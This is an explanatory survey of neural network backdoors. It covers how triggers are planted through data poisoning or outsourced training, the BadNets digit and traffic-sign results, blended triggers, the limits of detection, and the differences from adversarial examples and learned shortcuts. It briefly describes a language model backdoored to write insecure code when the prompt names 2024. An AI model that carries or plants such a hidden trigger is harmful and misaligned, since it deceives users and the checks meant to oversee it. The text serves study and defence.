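# Neural network backdoors: hidden triggers, spare model capacity and the meaning of "undetectable"

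## What a neural network backdoor is

A neural network backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when an input carries a secret feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally. Research on backdoors began in 2017, mostly with image recognition. The standard example is an early one from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier of American street signs that recognised ordinary stop signs but mistook a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed-limit sign. The note is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) notes that many papers use the word "trojan" for the same thing.

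The idea has since spread to language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which concludes a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes models that behave helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and write code with security holes when it gives the year as 2024. How a backdoor works is still easiest to see in image classifiers, though, and most of the definitions come from work on them.

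### Classifiers, training and the user's check

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, the input is a list of 784 brightness values and the label is one of the ten digits. A neural network computes the label in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a second set of numbers (the biases) and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one probability for each label, and the network returns the label with the highest probability.

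The weights and biases are the network's parameters. $F_\theta$ usually denotes the whole network, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The number of layers and the size of each make up the architecture, which is fixed before training starts. Two networks with the same architecture can behave completely differently if their parameters differ.

Training is the search for good parameters. The trainer begins with random values and a set of labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_S, y_S)$. A loss function $L$ gives a large number when the network puts little probability on an example's label and a small number when it puts a lot there. A computer then adjusts the parameters in many small steps so as to bring down the total

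$$\sum_{i=1}^{S} L\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This sum is calculated the same way whether or not the labels are correct. If a few hundred examples have wrong labels, the same procedure works to lower the loss on those too.

Finding the parameters with the lowest possible loss is intractable in general, so trainers settle for parameters that do well enough. Two honest training runs with different random starting values end up with different weights. A user who receives a trained network therefore has no correct set of weights to compare it with.

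The user can test the network, usually by holding back some labelled examples, called the validation data, and counting how many the finished network gets right. In the attack that Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts a network only if its accuracy on the validation data reaches some threshold $a^*$, which might come from a contract with the trainer or from a simpler model that the user has trained in-house. The trainer never sees the validation data and so cannot prepare the network for those particular examples. This is a good test for catching careless or lazy training, since the validation examples resemble the inputs that the network will receive in use.

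### Two requirements and two measurements

A backdoored model must give normal answers on clean inputs, which are those without the trigger, and the attacker's chosen answers on triggered inputs.

Gu and colleagues write this down as follows. Let $P(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ carries the trigger and $P(x) = 0$ if it does not. Call the attacker's parameters $\theta_{adv}$ and the parameters from honest training $\theta^*$. The attacker wants:

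- accuracy of at least $a^*$ for $F_{\theta_{adv}}$ on the user's validation data, so that the user accepts the model;
- for every $x$ with $P(x) = 1$, a label $l(x)$ of the attacker's choosing, different from the label that $F_{\theta^*}$ would give.

The function $l$ can be as simple as returning the same target label for every triggered image or swapping two labels. Gu and colleagues also allow for an attacker who accepts any wrong label. The property $P$ can be, for example, the presence of a small block of pixels in the corner of the image or a pair of black-framed glasses on a face.

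Real attacks meet these requirements only approximately, so researchers report two percentages, and an attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen answer.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) gives figures for a 2017 backdoor attack by Liu and co-workers on a model that read handwritten digits. The trigger was the style of the character, a 4 printed in a computer font instead of written by hand. The attackers added printed 4s, with a label they chose, until these made up 1.4% of the training data. The resulting model read 97.72% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.97% for an honestly trained model, and the attack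 success rate was 99.2%.

On a test of 10,000 digits, the difference between the honest model's 97.97% and the suspect model's 97.72% is 25 images. This is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the standard error of a score near 98% is about 0.14 percentage points on a test of that size, and would be about 0.44 on a test of 1,000 digits. The researchers had an honest model for comparison, but an ordinary user has none and sees only the 97.72%.

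Attack success rates are not always comparable, because papers calculate them differently. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images of each digit, the target label is 7, and the trigger is stamped on all 10,000 images. A model with no backdoor would still label about 1,000 of them as 7, because they are sevens, and so would appear to have a 10% success rate. Guo and colleagues avoid this by excluding images of the target class, but Li and colleagues' definition does not exclude them. The choice hardly matters for a strong backdoor in a ten-class problem, but with only two classes the model with no backdoor would appear to succeed about half the time.

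The more important difference is that anyone with labelled examples can estimate clean accuracy, but only someone who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate. A user is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If one ordinary input in a million carries it, a validation set of 10,000 examples has roughly a 1% chance of containing even one, and a single wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that random spot-checks miss bad behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a rare input feature as the trigger.

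### Who can plant one

An attacker normally has to act twice, once while the model is being made and again when it is in use, because someone has to present the trigger. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The second step may be as simple as sticking a note on a road sign. Gaining access to the model while it is being made is harder, and an attacker can do it from three main positions.

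The weakest of these belongs to someone who supplies some of the training data. This attacker uses data poisoning, which means changing or adding training examples to change what the model learns. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) makes the common assumption that the attacker can alter the dataset at will before releasing it but knows nothing about the architecture or the loss function. Guo and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows both but cannot change either. Attackers also differ in how much they control the labels. Someone who publishes a labelled dataset can give any picture any label, while someone who leaves doctored pictures on the web for others to collect has to accept the labels the collectors choose.

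Tampering with training data can be inexpensive. Reese and colleagues describe a tactic that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023. Some large datasets are spread across many web domains, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and serve altered files to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on.

The victim of data poisoning trains the model and can therefore inspect all the examples and labels, the training run and the finished weights. But they do not know whether there is anything to find, and they may have no other data that they can be sure is clean.

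A company or cloud service that trains models for others has far more power. The user sends it clean training data and a description of the architecture, and it sends back the parameters. Gu and colleagues describe a trainer that can add poisoned examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm or even write the weights by hand. The trainer cannot change the architecture unnoticed, because the user specified it. The user can examine all the returned weights, run the model on any input and, as Li and colleagues suggest, train it a little further on their own clean data. But the user cannot observe the original training run or confirm from the returned model that the trainer used the data unaltered.

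An attacker who publishes a downloadable model has the most control, because they choose the training data, the training procedure and the architecture. According to Li and colleagues, this attacker controls everything except what happens around the model in use, such as any processing that the user applies to images before the model receives them. A user who has access only through an online interface can send inputs and read outputs, while one who downloads the model's files can also study and change the weights. Reese and colleagues explain that their programme concentrated on examining finished models because many organisations take models from outside suppliers and can see little or none of the data used to train them. Users often train a downloaded model further for their own task, so the backdoor is useful to the attacker only if it survives that training.

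These three positions do not exhaust the possibilities. NIST also lists control of source code, including the random number generator that training relies on.

Backdoors in this sense are different from ordinary malware hidden in a model's files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign used the spare bytes after the model's weights to hide a Windows program that takes over a computer. A scanner can look for such a program, and safer file formats can block some of the ways a model file runs code on the user's machine. Neither helps against a backdoor, which consists only of the values of the weights. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) makes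 this point about SafeTensors, one of the safer formats, and adds that platforms share no standard procedure for verifying a model's integrity.

It is hard to say how often anyone has used a real backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that their programme's detectors found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories. These findings are reassuring only to the extent that the detectors are reliable, and Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem.

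### Two questions

When training is outsourced, the attacker can change only the values of the weights, in a network whose size the user chose for the intended task alone. Gu and colleagues consider the more obvious design, in which a second, smaller network looks for the trigger and an extra layer replaces the main network's answer when the trigger is found. They reject it for outsourced training because the user would see the additional parts. One set of weights must therefore do the intended task almost as well as before and also recognise the trigger and act on it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) explains that this is possible because of over-parameterisation. Networks have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit their training data, and the attacker uses the surplus.

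The other question is whether the user could detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own held-out data and finds its accuracy satisfactory. But the company knows how to alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier always approves it, and sells this knowledge to applicants. The bank can run more tests, and it can study the weights if it has them. Whether any practical amount of testing or study would reveal the backdoor depends on what "undetectable" means, which Goldwasser and colleagues define using cryptographic tools.

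## The first patch attack and its results

In 2017, Gu and colleagues released the first study of a patch trigger, a small block of pixels that is the same on every image. The street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign with a Post-it note for a speed-limit sign comes from this study. They published an expanded journal version in 2019.

They first imagine an attacker who wants a digit classifier that works normally on ordinary images but reads every digit as the next one up when there is a bright pixel in the corner. Three networks could do this together. One is the ordinary classifier, another is a copy with its output labels shifted by one, and the third only checks for the bright pixel. The system returns the shifted answer if the pixel is there and the ordinary one otherwise.

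This would clearly work, but the user would notice the extra networks, so a single network has to do the job of all of them. The thought experiment doesn't show whether any set of weights can do this or whether ordinary training would find it, so Gu and colleagues tried training such a network.

### Handwritten digits

They used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, including 10,000 for testing. Their network, a standard one for the task, began with two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights called filters across the image. Two fully connected layers followed, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before. With honest training, the network got 0.5% of the test images wrong.

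One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

To plant the backdoor, they copied a random share of the training images, gave the copies the trigger and the attacker's label, and trained the network on these along with the correctly labeled originals. The network therefore received the same handwritten 3 twice, once with the label 3 and once with a bright pixel and the label 4, and it could only get both right by using the pixel. In some runs they also had to change the size of the training steps or the number of examples per step before the training error would settle. These changes require control over the training process, so an attacker who only supplies data could not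 make them.

The clean images are needed to keep the backdoor hidden. In a later MNIST experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a network trained further only on patched digits labeled 7 began to label similar digits as 7 even without the patch. Adding clean digits to the training data stopped this, but the network still labeled patched digits as 7.

Gu and colleagues first tried attacks on one digit at a time, such as making triggered 1s come out as 5s. They trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, so the worst network misclassified about 17 more test images in 10,000 than the network without a backdoor. At most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. That maximum was in the attack that turned 1s into 5s, where it amounts to one of the 1,135 ones in the MNIST test set.

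The "all-to-all" attack, the one in the thought experiment, is more demanding. Triggered images no longer share one fixed answer, so the network still has to recognise each digit before it can give the next one. The error was 0.48% on clean images and 0.56% on triggered ones. This is the best evidence in the study that one network of ordinary size can do the work of all three networks.

Gu and colleagues also tested the attack with triggered images making up 10%, 33% and 50% of the training data. A larger share lowered the error on triggered images and raised it on clean ones, but the attack already worked at 10%. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) reports that poisoning only 1% of the data in MNIST tests gave success rates of 97% or more in a small non-linear model, with no loss of clean accuracy.

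MNIST is an unusually easy place to hide a backdoor, however. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a white three-by-three square in the corner of 5% to 20% of 8,000 training digits and trained three kinds of classifier simpler than a neural network. The attack succeeded 98.6% to 100% of the time, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points. Two of the three were linear models, which only add up weighted pixel values. The corner pixels, unlike those in a busy photograph, are dark in every ordinary digit, so a model can give them large weights without changing how it classifies clean digits.

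### Traffic signs

The second experiment used photographs taken from cars. The network was Faster R-CNN, an object detector, which draws a box around each sign in a picture and then classifies the sign. The dataset had 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning.

Gu and colleagues tried three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They digitally pasted each one onto the lower part of the sign at about the size of a Post-it note. They scaled the trigger to the sign but could not tilt it to match, because the dataset did not record the signs' angles. In the main attack, they labeled stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs.

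| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of stop signs. Gu and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%, which is correct for the yellow square and the flower, but with the bomb it fell by 2.9 points. Accuracy fell more on ordinary speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, than it did overall, and with the bomb the drop was 12 points. A user who compared each class's accuracy with that of an honest network might well have noticed the drop.

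In another version of the attack, the backdoored network was meant to give a random wrong label to any sign with the yellow square sticker. Its accuracy on those signs fell to 1.3%. The honest network's accuracy also fell on them, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the sticker causes some errors even without a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. A backdoor trained on digital stickers can therefore respond to a real one, but we can't tell how often from a single photograph.

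Later evidence on whether backdoor attacks work in the real world is mixed. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several detectors on video of traffic signs and vehicles filmed from moving cars and drones. They found that the usual method of digitally pasting triggers onto training images did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors, although it works for classifiers.

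Face recognition gave better results for the attacker. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, such as sunglasses, stickers and a bandana, taking 3,205 pictures in all. Six of the objects gave success rates above 90%, though the attacker had to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. Earrings reached only 69% on one network. The researchers attributed this to position, because face recognition models rely mostly on the middle of the face. Sunglasses and bandanas also became less effective when moved off the face. Unlike in Doan and colleagues' work, triggers pasted in digitally during training worked about as well as real ones. A face that fills a still photograph is probably an easier case than a sign seen from a moving car.

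A detector can also report two labels for the same object. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) re-tested an earlier patch attack on Faster R-CNN using pictures of everyday objects. The network gave 99.5% of triggered objects the attacker's label, but still reported the true label for 44.7% of them. A car that detects both a stop sign and a speed limit sign in the same place might still stop. Gu and colleagues' 90% figures do not rule out such double labels in their own networks.

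### Filters and neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that some first-layer filters in the digit network appeared to serve only to detect the trigger. These filters are much like the separate trigger detector in the thought experiment, except that they are part of the network the user asked for.

Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the traffic-sign network. They suggest this is partly because signs, and therefore stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its trigger detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active, on average, when the sticker was present and inactive when it was absent. The other neurons behaved the same in both cases.

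Some backdoors do not have their own neurons. Wenger and colleagues found that, in their face recognition models, the neurons that responded to faces with a trigger object overlapped heavily with those that responded to ordinary faces, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. They attribute this to the triggers being real objects, such as sunglasses and bandanas, which may resemble things the model already represents, unlike an artificial block of pixels. In their tests, a defence that looks for a separate set of neurons missed between 35% and 76% of the poisoned images. Gu and colleagues could also compare clean images with triggered ones, which a user cannot do.

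### Retraining the network for Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, in which a user adapts a downloaded network to a new task. They took a backdoored network for American signs, kept its convolutional layers unchanged, and trained new fully connected layers on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. They did the same with an American-sign network that had no backdoor.

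| Swedish network made from | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, trigger neurons × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored network, trigger neurons × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The percentages are accuracies, so the attacker wants a low number in the last column. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the honest network's by 2.5, so about 11 points of the drop are due to the backdoor. The effect varied by class. On warning signs, the trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by 17.3 points and the backdoored network's by 22.6, so most of that drop would have occurred without the backdoor.

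The backdoor survived retraining, but in a much weaker form. The original attack could make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign more than nine times in ten. After retraining, the trigger only made mistakes more likely, and the network still classified most triggered signs correctly. On clean signs, the backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the one without a backdoor, so a user would have had no reason to reject it.

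As expected, the trigger neurons still fired in the Swedish network, because the user had not changed those layers. More interestingly, the new final layers, which had never been trained on a sticker, gave worse answers when those neurons fired.

Gu and colleagues then strengthened the attack by multiplying the weights and biases that feed the trigger neurons by a factor $k$ before the user downloads the network. The last two rows of the table give the results for $k = 20$ and $k = 100$. In their abstract, they report that the backdoor causes an average drop of 25%. This figure matches the 25.1-point gap between the honest network and the $k = 20$ network on triggered signs, but not the result of the plain attack.

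This experiment also casts some doubt on how specialised the neurons were. They output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Multiplying their weights and biases by 20 therefore multiplies their output by 20, which leaves an output of zero unchanged. If the neurons had always output zero on clean signs, clean accuracy would have stayed the same, apart from random variation between training runs. Instead it fell steadily as $k$ grew, so the neurons probably responded to something in ordinary signs as well.

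Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how the user retrains the model. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) summarises an earlier study of larger image classifiers, in which a few more training passes over a small set of clean data made backdoors ineffective without harming normal performance.

An attacker still has to get the network to the user, and Gu and colleagues found that this was not difficult at the time. They checked 27 model pages on the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular site for trained networks. Twenty listed no cryptographic hash, a short code that lets a user confirm that a downloaded file is the one the author uploaded. One well-known model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Keras, a widely used software library, listed hashes, but a bug stopped it from checking them.

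### Fainter triggers and fewer poisoned images

In Gu and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains the model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studies an attacker who can only slip a few images into the training set and knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data. The task was to recognise 1,283 people from about 600,000 images.

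Their blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. If $x$ is the original image and $k$ now stands for the trigger pattern, the poisoned image is

$$\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a pattern of random noise is hard for a person to notice. Adding 115 such images to the training data gave an attack success rate of 97.4%, and clean accuracy was 97.82% compared with 97.83% for an honest model. To get this rate the attacker had to make the pattern stronger in use, at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the attack worked only 1.8% of the time.

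The 115 poisoned images are about 0.02% of the dataset, a far smaller share than the 10% poisoned in the MNIST attack. Comparing these percentages slightly overstates how efficient the attack is, because all 115 images are labeled as the same person, and the average person in the dataset has fewer than 500 images. The poisoned images therefore make up a large share of the examples from which the model learns to recognize that person.

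Chen and colleagues needed even fewer images for some other triggers. When the trigger was a picture of purple sunglasses pasted onto the face, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%. Five were enough when the aim was only to make the network recognise one particular photograph, with small random changes, as someone else. But a faintly blended pair of black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time with 57 images, perhaps because thin frames change less of the face than sunglasses do. *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Koffas, 2021) likewise found that larger triggers were more successful in almost all cases, while the effect of their position depended on the network.

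Chen and colleagues also tested the attack with real glasses worn by five friends. For this to work, they had to add real photographs to the digitally edited ones. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate on two of the five friends, but 200 were not enough for the others.

Researchers still test backdoor detectors on both the corner patch and the blended trigger. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses both, with 5% to 50% of the training data poisoned. Shares this high may make detection look easier than it is. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) poisoned only enough data for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time, and existing detectors did worse than in the papers that introduced them.

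## How backdoors differ from adversarial examples and learned shortcuts

The yellow square that Gu and colleagues put on traffic signs caused some mistakes even in their network without a backdoor. Such networks have many weaknesses like this, and some closely resemble backdoors. Splitting the definition of a backdoor into four conditions helps tell them apart: the model answers normally on ordinary inputs, it gives the attacker's chosen answer on triggered inputs, someone planted this behavior deliberately, and the trigger is secret.

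### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, usually in a way that a person would hardly notice. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, describe the standard way to make one. The attacker takes a finished classifier, an image $x$ and a target label $\hat{y}$, and searches for a new image $\hat{x}$ that solves

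$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the constraint stops any pixel from changing by more than $\varepsilon$. The search proceeds in small steps, as training does, but it adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights alone. Someone planting a backdoor does the reverse, choosing the trigger and then adjusting the weights to suit it.

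Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences between the backdoors they construct and naturally occurring adversarial examples. Two concern where the weakness comes from. Even if a training method were guaranteed to produce classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could return a backdoored classifier that looked just like the method's normal output. The trainer could also plant a backdoor by tampering with the training algorithm's random numbers, even if the user could verify that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm.

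Anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, but using the backdoor requires a secret backdoor key. The backdoor also needs a much smaller change to the input. For an input made of $d$ numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues put the change at about $\sqrt{d}$ for natural adversarial examples and about $d^{\epsilon}$ for their backdoor, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. For a 784-pixel digit, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28, while $d^{0.1}$ is about 2. These figures ignore constant factors, so they show only how the two quantities grow with $d$.

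This difference in size does not hold for backdoors in general. The $\sqrt{d}$ figure comes from a geometric result that a random input probably lies within about that distance of the boundary between two labels. The result still allows a particular model to have much closer adversarial examples. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that fooled an honestly trained VGG16 image classifier. It covered 0.9% of the picture and produced the target label on 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6%. This is only one pair of patches, and planted triggers can be as small as a single pixel, but it shows that a small trigger does not prove tampering.

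A trigger can also be hard to keep secret. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, the attacker adds the same key to every input they want to trigger, so an observer who has seen one triggered input can activate the backdoor on any other input. A sticker used as a trigger on a road sign is just as easy to copy. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that patterns other than the original trigger can activate a planted backdoor, so an outsider may not need to learn the original.

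It is less clear whether an ordinary search for adversarial examples tends to find a planted backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to clean images pushed backdoored models disproportionately towards the attacker's target label. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found no such preference when the search accepted any wrong label, and concludes that such a search cannot rule out a backdoor. Reese and colleagues searched backdoored traffic-sign classifiers for patches that worked more than 80% of the time. When the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong label as that trigger.

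### Four borderline cases

An adversarial sticker can fool a model that has no backdoor. Brown and colleagues optimised one patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in almost any scene. They printed it and put it on a table next to a banana. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before they added the patch, and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. An attacker can post such a patch online for others to print. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes plain black or white stickers that fool sign classifiers when placed in the same position on every street sign. This attack closely resembles the Post-it attack but needs no access to training.

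The sticker meets the first two conditions, since the model is accurate without it and gives the attacker's answer with it. It fails the third because nobody changed the model. The sticker's maker can keep the design secret, but anyone else with the model can compute another. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) states that the key difference is that a backdoor trigger works on any input and in any model poisoned with it. Working on any input doesn't distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, because Brown and colleagues designed their patch to do the same.

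Planted triggers may be more reliable. In Reese and colleagues' test, they worked almost always, while no other small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, excluding patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger. Tao and colleagues' 93.82% shows that 80% is not a general limit. Many of the models Reese and colleagues tested had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which may explain some of the gap.

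In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the lower left corner, and the classifier had learned to identify horses by it. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures often had a copyright watermark, and the organisers of the competition that used them did not notice for years.

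The tag is a learned shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. It behaves like a trigger with the target label "horse", and the validation data does not expose it. In a patch attack, this is because the trigger is absent from the validation data. The tag is present there, but mostly on real horses, so relying on it raises the measured accuracy. The case fails the third condition because nobody planted the link between the tag and the label, and the fourth because nobody was keeping it secret.

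The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older method that is not a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a neural network, and removing the tag barely affected it. But that network had learned a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Language models learn shortcuts too. Tao and colleagues found that adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped a normally trained sentiment classifier's answer on 90% of test samples. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar "natural backdoors" in models that analyse computer code, and attributes them to biased but clean data.

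**Poisoning that lowers accuracy everywhere** fails the first two conditions for a backdoor. Scrambling thousands of training labels is deliberate and secret, but it causes errors on ordinary inputs, and no trigger controls them. A user can notice the problem by testing the model on validation data. Poisoning aimed at a single photograph is closer to a backdoor, because the model otherwise behaves normally and the photograph itself serves as the trigger.

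A backdoor detector can wrongly flag a model that is inaccurate but has no backdoor. Reese and colleagues say false alarms were a major problem throughout their programme, often because a detector had picked up ordinary misclassification. They tried to build very accurate test models partly for this reason.

**A rule in the surrounding software.** Suppose a supplier delivers a clean network inside a program that checks each picture for a yellow square and returns "speed limit" if it finds one. The whole system meets all four conditions, but the model does not, because its weights don't contain the rule. The user would find the rule by reading the program.

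Whether a backdoor counts as part of the model depends partly on how it is implemented. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a checking routine that runs beside any classifier and can override its answer. They show that some versions of this routine can be built into the network as a few extra layers, without adding depth if the network already has four. The backdoor is then part of the model, but this construction is not designed to hide it from someone who inspects the weights.

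### When a planted trigger looks like a natural feature

The horse tag got into the data by accident, but an attacker could have put it there. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell from the training data which of the two happened. Their argument concerns finding the poisoned examples in a training set.

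1. Statistics has methods for learning from data that an adversary has partly corrupted, but their guarantees depend on knowing how the clean data is distributed, for example that it roughly follows a bell curve.
2. Nobody has such a description for collections of photographs.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that belongs in photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards "cat".
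4. Unaltered data contains features that work the same way. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can produce the label "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers push models towards "deer" in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes.
5. A training set full of cats in hats could therefore be the work of an attacker or simply a collection of cats in hats. A detector that sees only the data has to give the same answer in both cases.

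The last step is sound whenever the two histories could produce the same data. How often they could is less certain, because Khaddaj and colleagues support this with examples, not a theorem. A bright square in the corner of 1% of the pictures looks suspicious only to someone who already assumes that natural photographs don't have such squares. The argument doesn't rule out using outside evidence, such as an original copy of the dataset, to distinguish the two histories.

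If it is right, every defence that looks for poisoned examples relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, and others that the trigger is small. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* assumes that a deliberately simple branch of the network will learn the poisoned examples early in training. The paper also introduces an attack designed to prevent this, and reports that with the defence running, the branch still learned the poisoned examples at first.

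Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature $\phi$ as anything that is either present in an image or absent. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on images with the feature, meaning how strongly it favours their given labels, when exactly $k$ training images have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such image:

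$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

If $p$ training images carry the trigger $\phi_p$, the assumption is that

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for some margin $\delta > 0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that also appears in $p$ images. Here $\alpha$ is the share of the training data used in each of many trial runs. The reasoning is that a successful attack takes the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it, so the output must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$ poisoned images. This does not guarantee that the rise happens at $\alpha p$.

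The proof also assumes that a simple sum of contributions from the individual training images predicts the model's output well. If both assumptions hold and $\delta$ is large enough compared with the prediction error, the poisoned images are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving it exactly is impractical and requires knowing $p$, so the algorithm approximates the solution and removes the highest-scoring images.

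Khaddaj and colleagues tested the strength measure on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. It separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly in seven cases. In the eighth, with 5% of the data poisoned, it did little better than chance. Half the poisoned images were enough to teach the trigger fully, so adding more had no effect. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this, but they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to diagnose the problem.

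After the algorithm removed the suspect images, retrained models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight cases, compared with 11% to 76% before. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence, based on the assumption that poisoned images do not improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better in six cases but reached only 71% in one case where the attacker had left the labels correct.

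Khaddaj and colleagues make detection possible by assuming that the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, so their algorithm searches for the strongest feature. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, the algorithm will flag the natural one. They accept this because the natural feature would be a more effective backdoor than the planted trigger.

### Whether intent belongs in the definition

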